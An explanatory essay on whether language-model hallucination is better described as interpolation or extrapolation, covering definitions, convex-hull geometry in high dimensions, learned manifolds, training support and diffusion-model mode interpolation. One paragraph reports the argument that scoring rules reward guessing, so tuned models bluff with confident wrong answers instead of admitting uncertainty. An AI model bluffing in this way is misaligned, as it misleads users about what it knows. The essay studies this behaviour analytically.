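# Is AI hallucination better explained as interpolation or as extrapolation?

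## What hallucination is and what the two explanations claim

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and all sometimes hallucinate. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact, or output that contradicts the text a user supplied.

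In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a wrong title and a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007, respectively). The titles all sounded like computer science dissertations, so a reader who did not know the real one would have had little reason to doubt them.

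Two common explanations of hallucination sound like opposites. One is that the model blends or over-applies things it learned, which is a kind of interpolation. The other is that the model extrapolates when a question goes beyond what its training covered. The disagreement arises partly because both words have several meanings.

### Two kinds of hallucination, and confabulation

The older kind of hallucination contradicts the supplied text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and a summary that places it in "mountain ranges". The other kind contradicts facts about the world, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. The survey calls the first a failure of faithfulness and the second a failure of factuality.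 Many papers use an older pair of terms, "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for output that the source can neither confirm nor refute.

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed with the technology. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any statement the source document did not support, even a true one. Once people began asking models questions with no document attached, the word came to mean factual error in general.

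Researchers can disagree about whether an output is a hallucination. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would call this a hallucination, but a researcher on general question answering would not. Liu, Gangal and their co-authors therefore ask evaluators to specify in advance the reference world that determines what is true, the part of it available to the model, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if and only if at least one of its factual claims is false under that world and that rule.

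*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines extrinsic hallucination by whether an answer is consistent with the model's training data, not with facts about the world. In late 2024, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is out of date but agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination, though most other authors would. This narrower definition still leaves the cause open, because a model can depart from its training data on a subject the data covered well. The benchmark tests for that with questions drawn from Wikipedia, and tests separately for invented answers about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse.

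Confabulation is a hallucination in which the model invents a specific answer it has no basis for, such as a date or a citation. The word comes from medicine. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, a comparison of human psychopathology with model errors, describes human confabulations as false memories that fill gaps without any intention to deceive. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulation in a measurable way, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, under identical instructions.

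To detect confabulations, Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question, group them by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups, which rises as the answers vary more in meaning. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, this score separated wrong answers from right ones with an accuracy measure of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version that compared exact wordings reached 0.69. The models were small by today's standards, but the distinction behind the method still matters. Farquhar and colleagues separate confabulations, which vary from one attempt to the next, from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained them. The two may well have different causes, so a single explanation need not fit both.

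### Pretraining, post-training and parametric knowledge

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Multiplying these probabilities together gives a probability for a whole passage:

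$$\hat p(w_1,\ldots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\hat p(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})$$

Statisticians call this density estimation. Some unknown distribution $p$ generated the training text, and the model $\hat p$ approximates it. The usual training objective is to minimize the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over passages $x$ from the training text, which penalizes the model for giving real text a low probability. The objective doesn't measure whether a sentence is true, so it favors true sentences only to the extent that they are what people wrote.

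Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can easily avoid all errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by only reciting documents from an error-free training set. Both models are poor density estimates, though, because the first leaves out nearly all of the language and the second assigns no probability to sentences outside its training set. They prove that a model that fits the distribution well must make certain kinds of error, even when its training text contains none. They add that these errors are not specific to word-by-word prediction, since their argument applies to any method of fitting a distribution to text.

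Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights, without a supplied document. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) describes it as knowledge that models gain from pretraining. A chatbot relies on parametric knowledge when it names the capital of France with no search tool or supplied passage. When it summarizes an attached contract, it relies mainly on the contract, although its parametric knowledge can still affect the summary.

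A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions until it is post-trained. Huang and colleagues describe two common steps in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Post-training can also teach abstention, that is, declining to answer.

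Training can also teach a model to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that tuning models to do well on such tests makes them bluff. Their argument offers a reason why a model answers at all when its knowledge is weak. It does not settle where the particular wrong answer came from, which is the question that interpolation and extrapolation are meant to answer.

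### Who holds which explanation

In ordinary use, interpolation means estimating a value between known values, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock interpolates to estimate it at one o'clock and extrapolates to estimate it at midnight.

The best-known statement of the interpolation view is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). It begins with a Xerox photocopier that altered a floor plan. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled all three 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one image for regions that looked alike and reused it. Chiang argues that a language model likewise compresses the text of the Web, discards most of the detail, and reconstructs something plausible when a user asks a question.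 He calls hallucinations "compression artifacts". He adds that lossy compression often fills gaps by interpolation, as when an image program replaces a lost pixel with the average of its neighbours.

Chiang's examples do not quite explain false answers. His example of interpolation is a passage about losing a sock in the dryer, written in the style of the Declaration of Independence. It blends two things the model knows, but it is a joke, not a false statement of fact. The photocopier did produce false statements, but it did so by using one stored label in place of two others that resembled it. It did not average the three areas, since their mean is about 17.55 and that number appears nowhere on the copy. The interpolation view therefore contains two separate ideas, blending and over-application, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

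Later research has taken up both explanations. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) studies image generators and attributes their malformed hands to blending between clusters of training images. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) is closer to over-application, since it treats hallucination as a competition between faithful and unfaithful associations. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, objects to the compression picture. It proposes that a model removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and adds fresh randomness when it generates text. On that account, an invented detail would be new random material, and explaining it would not require finding two true facts that it lies between.

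The extrapolation view appears more often in surveys and technical papers. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, list "Extrapolation Beyond Training Data" as one of ten causes, with the example of a model that gives a specific population for the city of Atlantis. Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, writes that deep models interpolate well within their training support, roughly the range of material their data represents, and extrapolate poorly outside it.

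Some researchers who build hallucination detectors borrow from out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike those in training. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, draw parallels between the two problems. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat the choice of each next token as a classification so that they can adapt tools from computer vision, and they report strong accuracy on reasoning tasks. This is weaker support for extrapolation than it may seem, because a detector can succeed by picking up unusual traces that wrong answers leave inside the model, and a model could leave such traces while getting a familiar question wrong.

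Cao (2025), a scholar of cultural studies, makes the boldest version of the extrapolation claim in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*, arguing that "artificial hallucination has another name: extrapolation". When a chatbot makes up a reference, it combines a likely title, author and journal with a fake identifier to produce a publication that was never in the training data. But someone who favours interpolation could call the same fake reference a blend, because every part of it was familiar. Cao also attributes a chatbot's ability to write new poems in old forms to extrapolation, while Chiang attributes nearly the same ability to interpolation. The two words can describe the same output until each side says what the known points are and what counts as lying between them.

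In statistics, "interpolate" has another meaning, which can be set aside here because it only adds confusion. A model interpolates in this sense when it fits its training data with zero error, meaning that for every training input $x_i$ with recorded value $y_i$, the fitted function gives exactly $\hat f(x_i)=y_i$. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) explains why people were surprised that a model that memorizes its data, including the noise, can still predict new cases well. The simplest example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer of the closest training point. Under some smoothness assumptions, its long-run error is at most twice that of the best possible rule.

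Interpolation in this sense describes only what a model does at the training points. A model with zero training error may still face new questions that lie between those points or beyond them. Some authors mix the two meanings. Ettori uses both in one chapter, and Cao cites work on zero-error fitting as though it claimed that models never leave the range of their data.

### What a good explanation must do

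The two explanations can be compared on five specific cases. A user asks for the birthday of an obscure person, and the model gives a wrong date. A user asks about a person who never existed, and the model makes up a biography. A model answers "Einstein" to a question whose right answer is somebody else. A user asks what a passage says, and the model instead repeats a well-known fact that the passage contradicts. An image generator draws a hand with six fingers.

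A good explanation of hallucination has to separate false answers from true ones. This is hard because models constantly produce correct sentences that appear nowhere in their training text. Chiang notes that GPT-3, the model OpenAI built ChatGPT from, almost always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, and that most of its correct sums were not on the Web. If going beyond the training text were enough to cause a hallucination, those answers would have been wrong too. Blending isn't enough to cause one either, since it produces good paraphrases far more often than fake dissertations.

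An explanation of hallucination also has to predict where errors will fall before anyone has seen them. GPT-3's accuracy dropped to 10% on five-digit sums, but saying that those sums lay outside its training explains nothing unless there is an independent way to tell, such as counting how often similar sums appear in the training text. Given such a measure, extrapolation predicts errors where training text is thin or absent, while over-application predicts them close to well-covered facts, with wrong answers that resemble those facts.

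Finally, an explanation should help predict what reduces the errors. If a model fails because its training data lacked the relevant fact, then supplying the fact or teaching the model to abstain should help. If it fails because a famous fact interferes with its recall of a less famous one that it did learn, it already has the information it needs, and adding more text about the famous fact could make the problem worse.

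## Does high-dimensional data make every prediction an extrapolation?

The most exact meaning of "extrapolation" comes from geometry, and a computer can check whether it applies to a given input. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used this meaning to argue that neural networks extrapolate on practically every new input. (Neural networks, which include language models and most image classifiers, are programs that pass numbers through layers of simple units.) Cao extends the claim to the models behind chatbots. If the claim is right, it applies to a chatbot's true answers as much as to its false ones, so it may not help explain hallucination.

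### The argument from the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. A new point $x$ lies in the hull of the training points $x_1,\ldots,x_N$ if some choice of weights $\lambda_i$ gives

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i=1$$

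The argument of Balestriero and colleagues then runs as follows.

1. A model interpolates when the new input lies in the convex hull of its training data, and extrapolates when it does not.
2. When the data have more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never lies in the hull of any training set that people could realistically collect.
3. Neural networks do well on such data anyway, sometimes better than people.
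4. Networks therefore succeed while extrapolating, and knowing that an input lies outside the hull says little about whether the model will get it right.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) used the same definition a year earlier and observed that a model must extrapolate on data with many independent dimensions, even when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

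Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun challenged the common belief that an algorithm performs worse when it extrapolates than when it interpolates. They concluded that whether a point lies inside the hull is a poor guide to performance, and they asked for a better geometric definition of interpolation and extrapolation. Their argument therefore counts against the claim that chatbots go wrong because they extrapolate.

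### Why new points fall outside the hull

Ruis gives a simple example in a blog post also called *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. Suppose each coordinate of a data point is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 3, and the training points are the corners of the square that runs from 1 to 2 in each direction. A new point lands inside that square with probability 1/9. For a cube in three dimensions, the probability drops to 1/27, and in 20 dimensions it would be about one in 3.5 billion.

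Most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape also lies close to its surface. In a ball of radius 1, the share of the volume within distance $r$ of the centre is $r^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $r=0.9$, that share is 81% in two dimensions, 12% in 20 and less than 0.003% in 100. A new random point will therefore almost certainly be near the surface, where the flat faces of the hull seldom reach. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) shows that if 2.7 million random points are drawn from a 100-dimensional ball, the probability is above 99% that every point is a corner of the hull, so that none is a weighted average of the others.

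Balestriero and colleagues state the general result as a theorem about $N$ points drawn evenly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows,

$$\Pr(\text{new point lies in the hull})\;\to\;\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N>2^{d/2}/d\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } N<2^{d/2}/d\end{cases}$$

For $d=20$ the formula gives $2^{10}/20$, or about 51 points. For $d=40$ it gives about 26,000, and for $d=100$ about $10^{13}$, or ten trillion.

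The figure of 51 is far too low to take literally. In the paper's own measurements, the hull of a million training images, each described by 20 numbers, contained only 26% of new images. In seven dimensions, the formula gives fewer than two points, but enclosing any volume takes at least eight. Ruis, who reproduced some of the paper's simulations, estimates that an even chance takes about 250 points when they follow a seven-dimensional bell curve.

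Part of the trouble is that a limit can be inaccurate for small $d$. The larger problem is that a threshold of around $2^{d/2}$ answers a different question, which is how many points one can draw before any of them falls inside the hull of the rest. That happens long before a typical new point falls inside. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, worked out the share of the ball that the hull fills on average, which is also the chance that one new random point lands in it:

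$$N=\left(\frac{d}{2x}\right)^{d/2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr(\text{new point lies in the hull})\to e^{-x}$$

Setting $x=\ln 2\approx 0.69$ gives the number of points needed for an even chance. This is also a limiting formula, so the figures in the last column are approximate.

| Dimensions | Points needed, by the formula in Balestriero and colleagues | Points for an even chance, by the formula in Bonnet and colleagues |
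|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 40 | 26,000 | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 100 | 10¹³ | 10⁹³ |

The correction strengthens the argument, at least for a ball. How fast the required number of points grows with dimension depends on the shape of the data. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) notes that exponentially many points are enough to fill most of a cube, while a ball needs more. Real data fill neither shape evenly, so measurements on real data are better evidence than any of these formulas.

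### Measurements on images

Balestriero and colleagues used images from the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They cut a patch from the centre of each image, or shrank the whole image, and counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as they kept more pixel values, and was negligible well before they reached the full image.

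A natural objection is that a network does not classify raw pixels. It first turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that training has arranged so that images of the same kind end up near each other. The hull might work better there. To test this, they used ResNet-18, a well-known image network that describes each picture with 512 numbers, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. For comparison they used the same network before any training, and also a random mixture of the pixels. Some of the results, as the percentage of test images inside the hull, were:

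| Images and embedding | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained ResNet-18 | 90 | 26 | 1 |
| ImageNet, untrained ResNet-18 | 91 | 30 | 3 |
| ImageNet, random mixture of pixels | 81 | 48 | 22 |
| MNIST, trained ResNet-18 | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| MNIST, random mixture of pixels | 83 | 12 | 0 |

With only 30 of the trained network's 512 numbers, 99% of new ImageNet pictures already fall outside the hull. Being inside the hull also does not correspond to being easy to classify. A trained embedding is far better for recognizing pictures than a random mixture of pixels, yet at 30 numbers it puts fewer ImageNet pictures inside the hull (1% against 22%) and more MNIST digits (14% against none).

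Even when data have a simple underlying structure, new points can fall outside the hull of the existing ones, as a circle shows. A single number, the angle, specifies any point on a circle, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. But the circle curves, so the smallest flat space that contains it is a two-dimensional plane. However many points are marked on the circle, each lies outside the hull of the others, because any average of different points on the circle falls inside it.

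Simulations confirmed that the chance of interpolation depends on the dimension of the flat space containing the data. When Balestriero and his co-authors drew points from a one-dimensional curve that wound through more and more dimensions, the number of training points needed for a given chance of interpolation grew exponentially. The number stayed the same when they confined the data to a flat four-dimensional space and added empty dimensions around it.

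### Sentences as corners of a cube

For text, simple algebra gives the same result without simulation. A sentence saying that Ann or Bob plays chess or golf can be written as a list of four entries, for Ann, Bob, chess and golf, with a 1 for each word that appears and a 0 for each that does not. "Ann plays chess" is (1, 0, 1, 0). Longer texts work the same way, with one entry for each possible word at each position.

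Now suppose that some sentence $x$ is a weighted average of training sentences, and look at an entry $j$ where $x$ has a 1:

$$1=x_j=\sum_i\lambda_i x_{ij}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_{ij}=1\ \text{ for every } i \text{ with } \lambda_i>0$$

A weighted average of zeros and ones can equal 1 only if every number with a positive weight is 1, and can equal 0 only if every such number is 0. So if $x$ is a weighted average of training sentences, every sentence with a positive weight matches $x$ in every entry and is therefore $x$ itself. This means that a sentence outside the training set cannot be in the hull.

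Geometrically, lists of zeros and ones are the corners of a cube, and no corner is an average of other corners. Adding data does not change this. Bonnet and colleagues cite a theorem that, in $d$ dimensions, the hull of randomly chosen corners fills almost all of the cube's volume once there are more than about $1.21^d$ of them. In 100 dimensions that is roughly 240 million corners out of $10^{30}$. Even then, the hull contains no corner outside the sample.

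Under this coding, "extrapolation" means "not copied word for word". If the training text contains "Ann plays chess", "Bob plays chess" and "Bob plays golf", then "Ann plays golf" lies outside the hull whether or not it is true. The few strings inside the hull can also be false, because a model can repeat a mistake from the training text word for word. Since both true and false completions lie outside the hull, being outside it cannot explain why a completion is false.

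*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) proposes a finer division that improves on this somewhat. It keeps "interpolation" for points in the hull. "Extrapolation" covers points outside the hull that are still in the flat space through the data, which one can reach if the weights add up to 1 but some of them may be negative. "Hyperpolation" covers points outside that flat space altogether. "Ann plays golf" counts as extrapolation, because adding two of the training sentences and subtracting the third produces it:

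$$(1,0,1,0)+(0,1,0,1)-(0,1,1,0)=(1,0,0,1)$$

"Carl plays golf" is hyperpolation if "Carl" never appears in the training text, because its entry is then 0 in every training sentence and no combination of zeros gives a 1. The finer division separates new arrangements of familiar words from sentences with a word that is absent from the training text, but it doesn't show whether "Ann plays golf" is true.

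### Marcus's odd numbers

Long before this dispute, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks work well within the range of their training data and fail outside it. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) both describe his best-known example. Marcus trained a small network to output the number it received (the identity function, $f(x)=x$), using only even numbers written in binary. The network then handled other nearby even numbers correctly but gave nonsense for odd ones.

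An odd number counts as outside the range here because the network was trained on even numbers written in binary. Even numbers end in 0 in binary and odd numbers end in 1, so its training data never had a 1 in the last place and gave it no reason to produce one. If the numbers were instead treated as points on the number line, 7 would lie between 6 and 8, and the network would only have to interpolate.

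In this example, the convex hull puts the numbers that the network copied correctly in the same class as the ones it got wrong, because every unseen binary number, even or odd, is an unseen corner of a cube and so lies outside the hull. The flat space separates the two groups. The last digit was always 0 in training, so no combination of training examples can produce an odd number, while a varied enough set of even numbers can be combined to produce the remaining even ones. Marcus's claim holds in this case if "training range" means the values that each input feature took in training. His network had only three layers, so its failure is weak evidence about what a current language model can do.

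*Extrapolation in NLP* also reports a reply by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who wrote on Twitter that no method extrapolates. He argued that what looks like extrapolation from one case to another is interpolation in a representation that makes the two cases look the same. This may be true, but it risks being unfalsifiable, because a defender can explain any success on a new case by saying that the model's representation made it look familiar, and any failure by saying that it didn't. To predict whether a model will succeed, someone has to find the representation first and then check where the new cases lie in it.

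### Interpolation on a learned surface

François Chollet, the creator of the software library Keras, gives a fuller version of this reply in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He starts from the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural data occupy a small, smooth, curved region of the space of possible inputs. A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are $256^{784}$ possible images. Hardly any of them look like digits. The ones that do are connected, in the sense that a series of small changes can turn one digit into another, with nearly every image along the way still looking like a digit.

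Chollet uses "interpolation" to mean moving along this surface between training examples. Moving along the surface from one digit to another gives new digits, whereas averaging the two pixel by pixel usually gives a smudge, because the straight line between them leaves the surface. He argues that training fits a smooth function to the data, and that at some stage this function roughly follows the surface, which lets the network handle new inputs near old ones. Chollet calls this local generalization. It requires training examples that cover the surface densely, and it fails for inputs far from all of them.

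Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested the reply experimentally. He begins with an example of two neurons that respond to a position on a line. Each neuron's response follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at its own preferred position. Two positions are the training points, and every test point lies between them, so on the line all the test points are in the hull. But when one neuron's response is plotted against the other's, the line becomes a curve, and every test point falls outside the hull, which is the straight segment between the two training points.

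For example, suppose two neurons prefer the positions $-1$ and $1$, and each gives the response $e^{-(s-c)^2/8}$, where $s$ is the position and $c$ is the preferred one. Training points at $-1$ and $1$ produce the responses (1, 0.61) and (0.61, 1), which average to (0.80, 0.80). A test point halfway between them produces (0.88, 0.88), which is not on the line segment joining the two training responses. The test point is therefore interpolation by position but extrapolation by neural response.

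Bonnasse-Gahot then looked for the hidden "position" inside real networks. He trained several on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR, and studied the 128 units in the last layer before the decision. He compressed their values with autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, here of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. He then put the rebuilt values back into the original network and measured whether it still classified images as well as before. If it did, the narrow layer had kept all the information needed for classification. He also tried the method on artificial data whose true dimension he knew, and it gave the correct number.

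Four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve accuracy, and the better networks needed fewer. The great majority of test images lay within the convex hull of the training images in those dimensions. The networks were therefore interpolating by Balestriero and colleagues' definition, if it is applied in the autoencoder's space.

However, this result is weaker evidence than it looks, because with tens of thousands of training points in a handful of dimensions, nearly any new point from the same source will fall in the hull, including the ones that the network gets wrong. To compare images inside and outside the hull, Bonnasse-Gahot had to use the 16-dimensional version, where only about half of the test images were inside. There, closeness to a training point predicted correct classification clearly better than being in the hull did. Images inside the hull but far from any training point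 were more likely to be misclassified, while images just outside it but close to a training point were usually classified correctly. Hull membership sometimes helped a little, but not reliably. The main exception was a set of simple networks that did poorly on CIFAR-10, where some measures of distance did not show the pattern.

Neither side finds that the hull is a good guide to errors, and they disagree mainly about which space should define "between". Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right, since most predictions lie outside the hull of the raw data but close to the learned surface. He adds that networks probably do badly away from that surface.

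*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) tested a network trained on handwritten digits on printed ones. The network did fairly well on seven of the ten digits and badly on 6, 7 and 9. Letters of the alphabet had uniformly low similarity to the training digits in the network's internal geometry, with no sign of separate classes. The hull definition counts the ordinary handwritten test digits, the printed digits and the letters all as extrapolation, so ranking them by difficulty requires a measure of similarity.

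### How far the reply applies to language models

Bonnasse-Gahot's networks sorted images into ten classes. For that task, a network needs to keep only the information that separates the classes, so it is not surprising that four to eight dimensions were enough. A language model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens and distinguish a vast number of people, places and dates. Chollet writes that natural language also lies on a manifold, but the experiments on digits and photographs give no reason to expect that manifold to have so few dimensions.

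The choice of space also matters for language models. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) describes a small model that learned to add and multiply binary numbers. The experimenters withheld a block of neighbouring problems from training and then tested the model on it. When they chose problems with similar digits, the model did almost as well as on a random selection. When they chose problems whose numbers were close in value, its final accuracy was 4 to 6 percentage points lower. Withholding problems that were close in value therefore did more harm than withholding problems with similar digits, even though the model received only digits.

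*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tested inputs that certainly lie between two others. The researchers took pairs of sentences, fed several language models points on the straight line between the sentences' embeddings, and recorded the probability of answering "yes" or "no". If the models simply blended what they did at the two ends, the probability would always stay between the two end values, but in about 20% of cases it went outside that range by more than 0.05. An input inside the hull can therefore produce an output that is not a blend. Users can't type these in-between inputs, however, so the finding does not bear directly on everyday hallucinations.

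Some newer theory uses distance from the training data instead of the hull. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) considers all models of a given type that match perfectly on every text in the training support, and analyzes how much they can disagree about a text at most a distance $\delta$ away. They cannot disagree at $\delta=0$, which the paper calls the interpolation case, and the possible disagreement grows with $\delta$. This fits Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that closeness matters. But this approach depends on how one measures the distance between two texts, and changing a single digit can turn a true date into a false one.

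Closeness helps only if inputs that are close together have related answers. A slightly altered image of a 4 still shows a 4, but people with similar names need not have similar birthdays. An experiment in Chollet's book shows that a network can learn the labels of the MNIST training images even after they are shuffled so that they have nothing to do with the pictures, but it gets no better at predicting labels for new images. The same limit applies to extrapolation. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) prove in *Into the danger zone* that stable extrapolation is possible even in very many dimensions, but their guarantees are for extremely smooth functions, and how far one can safely extrapolate depends on how smooth the function is. A list of birthdays has no such smoothness. When a model does not know someone's birthday, the function it has learned can explain why it answers with a date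 rather than a colour, but does not make the right date more likely than any of the other 364.

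## What it means for a question or an answer to lie outside training support

"Outside the training data" has a second exact meaning, which comes from probability instead of geometry. Let $q(x)$ be the true probability of an example $x$, or its probability density if $x$ can vary continuously. The support is the set of examples with non-negligible probability:

$$S_\varepsilon(q)=\{x : q(x)\ge\varepsilon\}$$

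Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number. Unlike the convex hull, the support can have gaps, so a point can lie between training examples and still be outside the support.

### Support, sample and coverage

The support depends on the true distribution, so collecting more training data does not change it. A training set is a finite sample from that distribution and misses much of the support. Coverage is the amount of training data relevant to a particular point, and it varies widely within the support.

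A true sentence that gives a town councillor's birthday is in the support if somebody might well write it. The sample may still lack the sentence, and its probability is then part of the missing mass, the total probability of facts that the sample missed. If the sample does include the sentence, it may appear once or a thousand times.

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, sort a model's outputs into three groups. An output is hallucinated if it lies outside the support, memorized if it lies inside the support and within a distance $\delta$ of some training example, and generalized if it lies inside the support but farther than $\delta$ from every training example. Every output belongs to exactly one group, so a method that reduces the share of hallucinated outputs must increase the share of memorized outputs, generalized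 outputs, or both.

The training data may also come from a different distribution than the one that matters to users. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) therefore uses separate symbols for the distributions of real videos and training videos. A chatbot whose training text ends in 2023 has the same problem when a user asks about 2026.

Applying the definition to text raises two further difficulties. First, people often repeat popular misconceptions in writing, so a false sentence can be inside the support of human writing. Researchers who describe hallucinations as outside the support usually mean the support of a distribution that contains only true statements. Second, any particular long sentence is improbable. If each token has a probability of 0.1, a sentence of 20 tokens has a probability of $10^{-20}$, whether it is true or false. The definition therefore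 works better for short answers than for whole passages.

### Questions and answers

With a chatbot, the question and the answer can each be inside or outside the training support. We can judge the answer on its own or as a reply to the question. "Einstein" is a common answer to questions about physicists, so it is inside the support on its own, but outside it as a reply to a question about Niels Bohr.

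Judged as replies to their questions, the wrong answers in all five running examples are outside the support of correct answers. That is only another way of saying that they are hallucinations, so it cannot explain them. Judging each answer on its own separates the cases better:

| | Answer inside the support on its own | Answer outside the support on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Question inside** | A wrong date for an obscure person's birthday; "Einstein" in place of the right name | A hand with six fingers |
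| **Question outside** | A well-known fact in place of what an unusual passage says | A biography of a person who never existed |

The obscure person's birthday belongs in the top row because the person exists and people write about them. The error there comes from thin coverage, so calling it extrapolation has to mean that coverage is thin. The "Einstein" error can happen even when coverage is good.

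The passage is harder to classify because, although few writers contradict well-known facts, novelists and parodists do, so some such passages are inside the support. The six-fingered hand belongs in the right-hand column only if people born with a sixth finger are too rare to count. Each phrase of the invented person's biography may be familiar, but nobody would have written the whole biography.

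### Interpolation that leaves the support

Six-fingered hands in generated images are the clearest evidence that interpolation and extrapolation are not opposite explanations. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the score, the slope of the log-probability, $s(x)=\nabla_x\log q(x)$. The score points towards places where data are denser.

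In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues define a hallucination as a sample to which the true distribution gives almost no probability. They first used a dataset of single numbers that cluster in three narrow peaks, or modes, at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 of these numbers and used it to generate 100 million more.

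Any number more than six standard deviations from every peak counted as a hallucination, including everything from 1.3 to 1.7. A perfect model would produce such a number about once in 500 million attempts. The trained model produced enough of them to be clearly visible in the gaps between the peaks, though fewer farther from a peak. Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation.

The number 1.5 lies halfway between two groups of training points, so it is inside their convex hull. But it is far outside the support, because its true density is about $10^{-21}$, compared with 2.7 at the top of a peak. The number 1.27 is inside the support because it is within six standard deviations of a peak, but a sample of 50,000 has only about a 3% chance of containing any number more than five standard deviations from its peak. A model that generates 1.27 has therefore gone beyond its sample without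 hallucinating.

The cause lies in the shape of the score. Between the peaks at 1 and 2, with $\sigma=0.05$, the true score is very nearly

$$s(x)=\frac{w(x)\cdot 1+(1-w(x))\cdot 2-x}{\sigma^2},\qquad w(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(x-1.5)/\sigma^2}}$$

The true score is about −189 at 1.49, a strong pull towards 1, and about +189 at 1.51, an equally strong pull towards 2. The network learned a smoother function without this sharp jump, so the pull near the middle was too weak and some samples ended up there. When Aithal and colleagues generated samples with the true score instead of the learned one, they saw no mode interpolation.

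More training data, more denoising steps and greater distance between peaks each reduced the number of interpolated samples. When the experimenters moved the third peak from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between it and the peak at 2 than between the peaks at 1 and 2. In a square grid of 25 peaks, the model interpolated between nearest neighbours but not along the diagonals, and it still interpolated between nearest neighbours when the experimenters rotated the grid into a diamond.

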